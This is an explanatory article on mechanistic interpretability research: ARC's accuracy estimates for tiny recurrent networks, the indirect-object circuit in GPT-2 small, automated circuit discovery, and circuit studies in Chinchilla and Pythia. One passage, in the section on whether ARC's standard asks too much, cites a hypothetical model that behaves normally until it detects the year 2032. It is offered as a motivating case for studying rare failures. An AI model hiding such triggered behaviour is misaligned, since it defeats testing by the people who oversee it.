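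In the 10-parameter network, the first number creates two cases and the second divides each of them into three. If every further number also tripled the count, ten numbers would give 39,366 regions. At one bit per region, the explanation would contain almost three times as many bits as the 432 weights, which take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each. Training can't have done more optimisation than the weights can record, so an explanation this long could not be a full understanding. With 16 neurons, the count can grow much faster than this. Sampling doesn't have this problem because the computation needed for a run grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

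The 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, is already deep enough that ARC wouldn't accept a purely brute-force explanation. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. In the smaller network, if the two neurons had exactly mirrored weights, reversing the signs of both inputs would only swap the neurons' roles, so checking three of the six wedges would be enough. Using a symmetry that is only approximate saves computation and bits but introduces some error.

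ARC produced two estimates of this network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and amounts of computation. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so the researchers also added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy versions. The estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The researchers think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure than with the 10-parameter one. They also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

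### Five neurons out of sixteen

With 432 parameters, brute force is no longer an option, so ARC looked for neurons whose values have a recognisable meaning. It started with neurons 2 and 4, which have no strong inputs from any of the others. Rounding their weights to whole numbers gives

neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 ← ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

where the right-hand sides use the values from before x arrived. Together, these neurons keep track of the largest number so far. Suppose their sum is M when x arrives. Neuron 2 becomes M, the old maximum. Neuron 4 becomes the amount by which x exceeds M, or 0 if x is smaller. The new sum is therefore the new maximum.

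Three more neurons build on these two:

neuron 7 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

neuron 6 ← ReLU(neuron 2 − x)

neuron 1 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − x)

Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same for the maximum without the second-to-last number, and neuron 1 for the maximum without the third-to-last. With exact whole-number weights, the sequence from the start of this section would give these values:

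| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. Leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. In the last row, neuron 1 leaves out 1.5. Its value is 0, so the largest of the remaining numbers exceeds the latest number, 1.2, by 0. The second-largest number is therefore 1.2. (All these maxima count 0 as if it were part of the sequence, but for ten numbers this matters only when fewer than two are positive, which happens about 1% of the time.)

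ARC extended the pattern to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. The hand-built network is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained network.

The account of the trained network remains incomplete for three reasons. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so researchers can't isolate them in the same way. ARC also hasn't matched most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one, which has six more neurons. Finally, the weights are only approximately whole numbers, and ARC did not work out the resulting errors, which grow as the formulas become more complicated. For example, the errors of four other neurons carry over to neuron 1.

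This falls far short of ARC's standard. If we use the hand-built network's 99% accuracy to estimate the trained network's accuracy, we are off by 3.7 percentage points. Sampling does about as well after 33 runs, which take fewer than 100,000 multiplications. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough. It expects that a solution would have to combine the search for meaningful neurons with the symmetry methods from the 32-parameter network, mostly by algorithm.

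### What readers found

ARC set this as a public challenge, and at least two readers attempted it. One of them, Martin Keane, found that almost every ablation badly damaged the network's accuracy, so a small circuit inside it can't account for most of that accuracy. But when he set every input except the two largest to zero, the accuracy rose to 100% and the mechanism became much easier to see.

In this simplified setting, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step. Its final angle shows when a number arrived, and the output weights turn that angle into a position. A second pattern, about a quarter as large, moves the answer from the largest number to the second-largest. Its sign depends on which of the two came first.

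Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step. Once those are fixed, the later steps combine into a single matrix that can be analysed with ordinary linear algebra. But each ordered pair of positions has its own matrix, so ten positions give 90 matrices.

Another reader found that the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely matched weighted sums of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depended on how long ago the largest had appeared. Neuron 8 is not among the five that ARC decoded, so this added to ARC's work, though the reader called the explanation far from complete by ARC's standard.

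Neither attempt produced an estimate of the network's accuracy. Someone replying to Keane asked for one, and pointed out that producing it would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Setting eight inputs to zero also removes the network's errors, which most need explaining. The real network is wrong on 4.7% of sequences, while the simplified one is never wrong, so the eight zeroed inputs must contribute to the errors. An estimate of 100% accuracy would be no better than one made by sampling about 20 sequences.

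No person or AI system appears to have published a solution since. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's vice-president of research still described networks like these as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" (Hilton, 2026).

### Whether the standard asks too much

This standard can seem unreasonable. The formula for neuron 4 fits on one line, and ARC's researchers know enough about the task to build a better network by hand. People understand engines without being able to calculate breakdown rates from the drawings. And ARC wants to deduce an accuracy that anyone with a laptop can measure in under a second.

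ARC uses the estimate only as a test, because a description in words can have gaps that nobody notices, while a calculation with the same gaps gives a wrong result. The noisy versions of a network improve the test, because someone who understands a network should be able to say roughly how much a small change to its weights will affect its accuracy.

The 432-parameter network would remain unexplained even under a looser standard. If we ignore accuracy and ask only what each neuron does, we have no answer for most of the 16. The hand-built network shows that researchers understand one way to do the task, but the trained network may do it another way.

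The objection is stronger when researchers can describe every part of the network and still can't produce a good estimate. As with the compact proofs, they may understand the network but lack a technique for the calculation. Mechanistic estimates are less demanding than proofs, though, because they don't have to allow for the worst case.

An estimate could also meet the standard without helping anyone understand the network. ARC expects most networks to be too complex for people to understand fully. It imagines explanations written in a formal language for an algorithm to read, which might be as long and as incomprehensible as the network's weights. *AlgZoo* says that "ambitious" and "mechanistic" fit ARC's approach, but that "interpretability" may not.

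So ARC's standard and human understanding are different goals, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A description of the neurons is enough to learn what method a network uses, but not to estimate how often it will do something rare and disastrous. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Sampling doesn't help much with such cases either. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find it. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

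### Estimates by algorithm

ARC regards its analysis of the small networks mainly as a warm-up for developing algorithms that produce estimates automatically. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works, but only for untrained MLPs (networks made entirely of feed-forward layers) with random weights.

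In the first layer, for example, one can find a neuron's average output without running the network. If the inputs are Gaussian, the neuron's weighted sum of them is Gaussian too, with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ equal to the length of the neuron's weight vector. Its average output after ReLU is then exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

From the second layer onwards, the values are no longer exactly Gaussian. Wu and colleagues describe them with cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances. The higher cumulants of a Gaussian distribution are all zero, so they measure how far the values are from Gaussian. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

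For networks of a fixed depth and large width n, the best version reaches a small error ε in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) also reports that it did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities to within 30% when they were 100 times too small for sampling to detect with similar computation. However, it often took longer to run than sampling, since ARC had not optimised it for real hardware.

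This method does not carry over to the 432-parameter network. It relies on the values staying close to Gaussian, which they do in wide random networks. In a trained network, particular higher-order departures from Gaussian can become important, and there are far too many to track them all. ARC hopes the algorithm could use some form of "advice", updated at each training step, to identify the ones that matter. Recurrent networks are also harder because they use the same weights at every step. ARC expects even random ones to be much harder than random MLPs, since interesting structure is far more likely to appear in them by chance.

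In 2026 ARC also ran a contest on the problem with the company AIcrowd. Entrants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average activity of the last layer's neurons within a fixed computation limit. They could use any method, including sampling, and the organisers encouraged them to use language models.

In the first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and formulas alone could not win. According to the blogger jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311 on the public board, the best published methods ran the networks on carefully chosen inputs. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value and found that the method would still have placed only about fifth. Two teams discovered that multiplying the formula's answer by roughly 0.992 made it three times better. They found the number by trial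 and error and nobody could derive it, so the correction is useful but not mechanistic.

Language-model agents ran most of the experiments in the final batch of write-ups, and one 82-page report came from someone who never opened a code editor. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced that the second phase would use wider, shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. Formulas tend to do better on such networks. Neither phase included trained networks.

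In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, describes its programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a trained network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. Christiano puts the chance of the second at less than 50%, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete.

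## Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small, and attempts to do the same in larger models

GPT-2 small has more than 100 million parameters, and nobody expects to account for all of them the way ARC hopes to account for 432. Wang and colleagues instead chose one narrow skill and tried to find out which attention heads produce it and what each head does. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", who receives the drink, not "John", who gives it. The receiver is the indirect object of the verb, so they named the task indirect object identification.

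### The task

The sentences come from 15 templates. In one, two people are working somewhere, and one gives the other an object. A program fills in random first names, places and objects, and half of the template versions swap the first two names. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, a gap that makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong name.

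This scoring is lenient because it ignores every word except the two names. The average probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the same task, apparently because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name is more probable than every other token.

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claim that the heads they found do roughly this.

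To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences have the same grammar as the original ones but no repeated name, so the average still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which one. The study therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it comes to expect a name.

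### Working backwards from the answer

A head can affect the answer directly, by adding something to the residual stream that the final step uses, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Ordinary activation patching mixes the two effects. Wang and colleagues separated them with a method they call path patching, which tests the connection from one head (the sender) to a later part of the model (the receiver):

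1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and save what every head outputs.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head held at its saved output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. Save what the receiver computes.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver to this saved value, and measure how far the right name's lead falls.

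Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through one of them. The MLP layers run as normal, so an effect that passes through them still counts as direct.

Wang and colleagues first made the output the receiver and tried each head as the sender. Three heads raised the right name's lead substantially and two lowered it. The researchers then made the three helpful heads the receivers, found the heads that influence them, and repeated the process back towards the start of the model.

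At each stage, the researchers also had to choose whether to test a head's query, key or value input. The weight a head gives to an earlier token depends on how well the query, a vector computed at the current token, matches the key, a vector computed at the earlier one. The value, a third vector, determines what the head copies from that token.

### One sentence through 26 heads

The finished circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from 0, and the positions refer to the sentence about Mary and John.

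| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Find the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Find the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
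| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The previous-token heads first record in the residual stream at "went" that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. The induction heads provide the same information by attending to "went", because the preceding token recorded there matches the current token. The residual stream at the second "John" now encodes both that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before.

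At the last token, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) give about half of their attention to the second "John" and copy information from it to the last token. This information becomes part of the name movers' queries and makes them match "John" poorly, so the name movers give an average of 59% of their attention to "Mary". They then add a vector that raises the logit of whichever name they attend to.

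Wang and colleagues checked the last step by calculating what each name mover would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads instead lower the logit of the names they attend to. It is unclear why training would produce such heads, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident, so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

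The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on the name itself or its position. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output on altered sentences. Some had new names in the same places, and others had the first two names swapped. The right name's lead then came close to

lead ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it concerns the other name. With the right name information but the wrong position, the formula predicts a lead of −1.32. The measured lead was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Position therefore matters more than the name. It also seems to be relative, meaning that the heads pass on how far apart the two "Johns" are, because adding words at the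 start of the sentence changed nothing.

### How well the circuit passed its tests

With every head ablated except these 26 at their proper positions, the right name led by 3.10 logits, which is 87% of the full model's lead.

The faithfulness score alone establishes little, because a smaller circuit scores better than the full one. Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the backups, the negative heads and a few weaker ones. The correct name's lead in this circuit was within about 0.1 logits of its lead in the model. The smaller circuit probably scores better partly because it lacks the two negative heads. Removing only those two from the full circuit raises the lead to 4.07, higher than in the intact model.

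The smaller circuit did worse on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, exposed gaps in it but not in the 26-head circuit. A deliberate search, however, found sets whose removal opened gaps of up to 3.09 logits in the 26-head circuit, and similar gaps in the smaller one. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Nobody could explain why removing this combination was so damaging, so the result didn't help to locate what was missing.

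The circuit passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Removing each head had to change the lead by only 1% of its original value, after a suitable set of other heads had been removed. Removing all four S-inhibition heads cut the circuit's lead to 0.24 logits, while the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 each accounted for about 0.04 logits.

In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that removing components can make an incomplete circuit count as complete. This is because the completeness test only removes components that belong to the circuit, so it runs fewer checks on a smaller one. They also show that a circuit can count as faithful, complete and minimal and still contain a smaller circuit that meets all three criteria.

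### Heads that take over after damage

Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all three name movers at once, but the lead fell by only 5%. The backup heads, which had contributed little before, now raised the logit of "Mary". The negative heads lowered it less, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it. Researchers often call this kind of compensation self-repair.

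A researcher who only removed the name movers and measured the drop in performance would conclude that they hardly matter, although they have the largest direct effect on the answer of any heads. Self-repair also makes the circuit harder to define, because which heads produce the answer depends on which ones researchers have removed.

Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads by keeping those that had an effect above 2% and no other role. Only four of them behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two concentrate on "John". The researchers suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. They did not test this, or work out how the absence of the name movers triggers the backup heads.

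### Where the 87% comes from

Wang and colleagues got the 87% from one of many ablations they could have used. Miller and colleagues list six choices researchers make when computing such a score, including what to replace, what to replace it with, and at which tokens. They compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

They then varied the choices for the name circuit:

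- Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating the connections outside the circuit instead gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing the averages with activity from a single three-name sentence lowered the scores.
- Ablating at every token, rather than keeping each head active only at its proper positions, lowered them too.
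- Averaging over more three-name sentences raised them. The original averages used about seven per template.
- Scores were higher for sentences that name the giver first than for those that name the receiver first.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matches what Wang and colleagues claim, which uses individual connections and specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. The circuit therefore typically favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so something outside the circuit must weaken that preference. Miller and colleagues argue that a researcher who had started with another method would have been less confident in this circuit.

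The roles in the table may still be right. The evidence for the name movers, for example, includes what they attend to and copy, which doesn't depend on the score. But a score of 87% doesn't show that the circuit contains 87% of the mechanism.

### What the study left out

Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in every test of the circuit, so the 87% is the score of 26 heads together with all 36,864 MLP neurons. They found that removing the first MLP layer reverses the model's preference between the names. Removing any one of the other 11 does little harm, but removing all 11 together gives the correct name a lead of −1.1, which means the model prefers the wrong one. The MLPs are therefore necessary, but Wang and colleagues did not work out what they contribute.

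The account of the heads also does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or exactly how the model represents the name's position. In earlier research, induction heads continued a repeated phrase. Here they supply a position instead, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. For lack of time, Wang and colleagues also skipped some checks on the weights of the duplicate-token heads.

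The explanation also has a gap when it comes to other kinds of sentence. The circuit depends on detecting a repeated name, so Wang and colleagues guessed that repeating the right name as well would confuse the model. They added a sentence about the receiver, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives her something. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead did not raise the error rate.

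That is a successful prediction, though they concede that someone could have thought of the trick without the circuit. The result also counts against the simple description of the method. Crossing out every repeated name would leave no name to output here, yet the model still prefers "Mary" 77% of the time. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which never happens in the original sentences and which the analysis does not cover.

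A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, found that only a few heads directly affect the answer, as in GPT-2 small. Some of them don't attend to either name, which suggests that GPT-2 medium uses a more complicated method.

### Letting a program search

Finding the name circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* divides such projects into three steps: choose a behaviour and a way to score it, choose the components, and patch connections until only the important ones remain. Its algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step.

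ACDC needs a set of prompts, a matching set of altered prompts, and a threshold τ. It measures damage with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of predictions is from another, which is zero when they are identical. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with every connection in the circuit.
2. Go to the output, and take the connections that lead into it one at a time.
3. Replace what the connection carries with what it carries on the altered prompt. If this raises the divergence from the full model by less than τ, delete the connection for good.
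4. Move back to the next component and repeat, until reaching the input.

Each connection requires one test, and GPT-2 small has 32,923 connections if each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. A run on the name task with a simpler graph and 50 sentences took eight minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours.

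On the name task, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26, which were enough to complete the task, but it missed the negative heads. With a much lower threshold it found them, in a circuit of 443 connections that also included many heads with no known role in the task. ACDC was worse at finding the negative heads when the score was the right name's lead, because deleting those heads increases the lead. Some of these runs found circuits with leads of over 15 logits, about four times the full model's, so these circuits describe GPT-2 poorly even though they do the task very well.

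ACDC did better on a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and these covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

### From thousands of tests to three runs

Testing connections one at a time becomes expensive in larger models, where the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect of every patch at once. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as a given activity changes:

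estimated effect = (activity on the altered prompt − activity on the original) × gradient of the score

Running the model on each of the two prompts gives the activities, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives all the gradients. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used these to estimate the effect of each connection and kept the connections with the largest estimates. This takes three passes, while ACDC can need tens of thousands.

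The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with a connection's value. If the value is 1.0 on the original prompt and 3.0 on the altered one, and the gradient at 1.0 is −0.5, the estimated effect is 2.0 × −0.5 = −1.0. But the true effect might be only −0.5 if the score levels off between those values.

Errors like this are common. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about double their size. The method also fails with KL divergence, ACDC's usual measure, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been changed, which makes every gradient zero.

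Despite these errors, attribution patching matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Those circuits are incomplete and may contain unnecessary connections, so matching them is a limited test of accuracy. Syed and colleagues suggest using attribution patching to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better than attribution patching alone.

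Later versions try to correct for the curve. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, one uses integrated gradients, which combines the gradients at several points between the two activations instead of relying on one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

The basic method can still fail badly on GPT-2's name task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used it to find circuits containing 5% of the connections. The circuit found on sentences that name the receiver first had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those same sentences. The circuit found on passive sentences scored −0.52 on those. A negative score means the circuit moves the answer in the wrong direction.

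Even when a search works perfectly, it produces only a list of connections. ACDC can show that head 9.9 affects the output, but not that the head copies names or that its query contains the position of a repeated name. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments for each of those claims. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced ACDC, lists automating this work as a direction for future research.

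### Can a search guarantee the right circuit?

If a circuit is any set of the model's connections, GPT-2 small has 2³²⁹²³ circuits, a number with more than 9,900 digits. No program can try them all, so a practical algorithm has to find a circuit without checking every one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that for many basic versions of the problem no efficient algorithm exists, even for plain feed-forward networks and even if an approximate answer would do. This result assumes, as is standard, that certain famously hard problems have no fast solution.

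Some of the proofs are reductions, which show that finding circuits is at least as hard as another problem already considered hard. One such problem is finding a large group of people in a social network who all know each other. If a mathematician can quickly turn any social network into a neural network whose circuit reveals this group, then a fast way to find circuits would also be a fast way to find such groups.

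These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every network, including networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. Trained networks may have structure that makes them much easier to analyse. The results also don't rule out methods that usually work but offer no guarantee, such as ACDC and attribution patching, or guarantees about particular networks small enough to check.

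The more immediate problem is knowing whether a search has succeeded. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several search methods 30 times per task, each time with 100 prompts, and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. The more faithful circuit sometimes did worse on new prompts, so choosing by faithfulness would have meant discarding the better circuit. In one comparison that used zero ablation, choosing this way lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points in the misranked cases.

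Results can also depend on the choice of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changes the circuits found with integrated gradients, even though the behaviour is the same. It offers a way to certify that a circuit will stay the same if the set of examples changes within stated limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses tools from neural network verification, which proves facts about a network over a whole range of numerical inputs, to prove that a circuit stays faithful throughout such a range. Testing sampled inputs can't prove this, since a small change to an input may break a circuit that passed on every input tried.

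Both guarantees concern which components a circuit includes. A circuit can be certified as stable even if no one has explained how it works, and neither guarantee shows that the certified circuit is the only one that would pass.

Other researchers have tried to make the search more general. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single program to delete connections while keeping the circuit faithful. The program found faithful circuits for 12 behaviours and for another that was not in its training. All of these circuits were in GPT-2 small, and a first filter had already removed some connections before the program started.

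### The same methods in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) was an early test of circuit analysis on a large model. It examined how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, answers multiple-choice questions on subjects such as sociology by giving a letter from A to D.

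To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to know which answer is right and then produce the matching letter. A smaller Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters was right 32% of the time when scored on the text of the answers, but only 26% when it had to choose a letter, which is about chance level. The large model scored 65% on the text and 68% on the letters. Even when the question just asked which option matched a given word, only the large model could reliably pick the letter.

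Lieberum and colleagues set out to explain only the second skill, not how Chinchilla identifies the better answer to a question about Marx.

They first measured how much each component directly raised the right letter's logit relative to the other three. Since the logits are a sum of the components' contributions, apart from a rescaling step, one run of the model was enough to measure every component. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying the activity of all 45 from one question into another with a different right answer shifted the model's answer towards that of the first question, and recovered most of the model's performance.

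The heads fell into four rough groups:

- "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output.
- "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one particular letter, whatever the answer is.
- "Amplification" heads seem to strengthen information that is already present at the last token.

Earlier in the model, other heads attend from the last token to the text of the right answer. These "content gatherers" pass on information about which option is right, which the correct letter heads use in their queries. So the last stage resembles the name circuit, in which earlier heads also determine what a copying head attends to. Lieberum and colleagues had only preliminary evidence for this part of the circuit and did not find the rest.

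The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They suspected that later parts of the model weaken logits that are too strong, or that backup heads like those in GPT-2 distort the results of patching. Most of the 13 MLP layers contributed strongly to one or two letters and sometimes worked against the others. The researchers treated each layer as a single unit and did not look at its neurons.

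### "The second item in a list", but not quite

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to establish what information the correct letter heads use, precisely enough to predict the heads' behaviour on new kinds of prompt. Circuit studies often omit this step.

On ordinary questions, keeping only three dimensions of the variation in the heads' queries and keys did not harm their performance. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. Four points need at least three dimensions to all be equally far apart. The query points towards the cluster for the right answer.

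The obvious interpretation is that these dimensions represent "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. If so, the heads should work with any labels. Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts to see:

- Using different punctuation between the options, or dropping the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only between a third and a half of the performance, measured by the model's loss.
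- With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute.

The queries and keys for the random letters pointed in roughly the same directions as those for A to D, but less strongly. The heads therefore seem to use both position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues described the heads with a six-line program, but warned that its variable names, such as "item_nums", are only approximately right. We can't tell from the program what the heads would do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D. A more exact description would have to use the vectors and matrices that the program was meant to replace.

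The evidence that circuit analysis scales to larger models is mixed. The methods for locating components needed little change to work at 70 billion parameters. Working out what the components compute was slow, even for one type of head in the last stage of a narrow task, and the resulting explanation held only for the usual labels.

More recent work on larger models relies mainly on automatic search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* applied attribution patching with integrated gradients to three models with three to four billion parameters each, enlarging each circuit until its faithfulness reached 85%. Because 85% was the stopping point, the score is not independent evidence that the circuits are right.

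*Query Circuits* (2025) returns to the question set that Lieberum and colleagues used, but looks for a separate circuit for each question instead of one circuit for the whole task. It tests whether the circuit alone can reproduce the answer, and whether everything outside the circuit can. The parts outside always scored close to random, even when the search method had chosen a poor circuit, so only the first test distinguished between methods. Finding a circuit for one question avoids the problem of varied inputs, but means giving up any claim about other questions. Researchers at Anthropic have accepted the same limit, with circuits built from learned features instead of heads.

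## Recalling which sport an athlete plays: a project that stopped at the neurons

The circuits in GPT-2 small and Chinchilla consist mostly of attention heads. Neither study explained individual MLP neurons, although MLP layers contain most of a transformer's parameters. In December 2023, a Google DeepMind team reported an attempt to do so in *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts on how MLP layers recall which sport an athlete plays (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023). The team narrowed the question to five layers, could not explain those neuron by neuron, and essentially gave up after six or seven person-months.

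### Why athletes

The team wanted to study superposition in a real language model, because most earlier work on it used toy networks. Researchers usually find circuits by looking for a handful of important components, which doesn't work when thousands of neurons each contribute a little.

Facts seemed likely to involve many neurons in this way. There are always more facts for a model to learn, so training favours packing them tightly, whereas a model that can already pick the right name in a sentence has little more to learn about that task. Facts of the same type also rarely interfere with each other, because the model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token. And the model has to read a person's name as a whole. It can't simply attach a sport to each token, because "Adam Smith", "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith" share tokens but refer to unrelated people.

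The team chose Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers, because it was the smallest that could recall the sport for many athletes. Each prompt gave one example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The answer was always baseball, basketball or American football, so the golf example did not favour any of them.

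From several thousand athletes, the team kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. This threshold excludes some lucky guesses but not all of them. If the model guessed at random among the three sports for a thousand athletes it didn't know, it would be right about 333 times before any filtering.

### Shrinking the problem to five layers

Google DeepMind's second post describes how the team worked backwards from the answer with path patching, swapping in the model's activity for athletes who play another sport. Only a small set of components directly affected the answer, and the attention heads among them mostly read from the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport had to be present at that token already.

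The most important of these heads was 16.20 (head 20 of layer 16). The team multiplied its weights by the model's output weights for the three sports. This gave them a fixed linear formula, or readout, that turns the vector at the athlete's name into a score for each sport. They then replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this readout.

The readout also worked on earlier layers, and by layer 6 it gave the right sport for about 90% of athletes. Feeding in only the name instead of the full prompt made little difference. Replacing the output of every attention layer after the first two with its average also made little difference, but ablating either of the first two ruined the result. The first two attention layers evidently combine the parts of the name at its last token, and the MLP layers then do most of the recall.

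| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Layers 0 to 15, then the readout | 98% |
| As above, with only the name as input and no attention after layer 1 | 94% |
| As above, but stopping after layer 6 | 85% |
| As above, without MLP layer 1 | 81% |

For athletes whose names consist of exactly two tokens, the team could go one step further. When they held the attention weights fixed, the first two layers did nothing more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 turned this sum into a vector from which the readout got the sport right 86% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. (This figure isn't comparable with the table, which includes longer names.)

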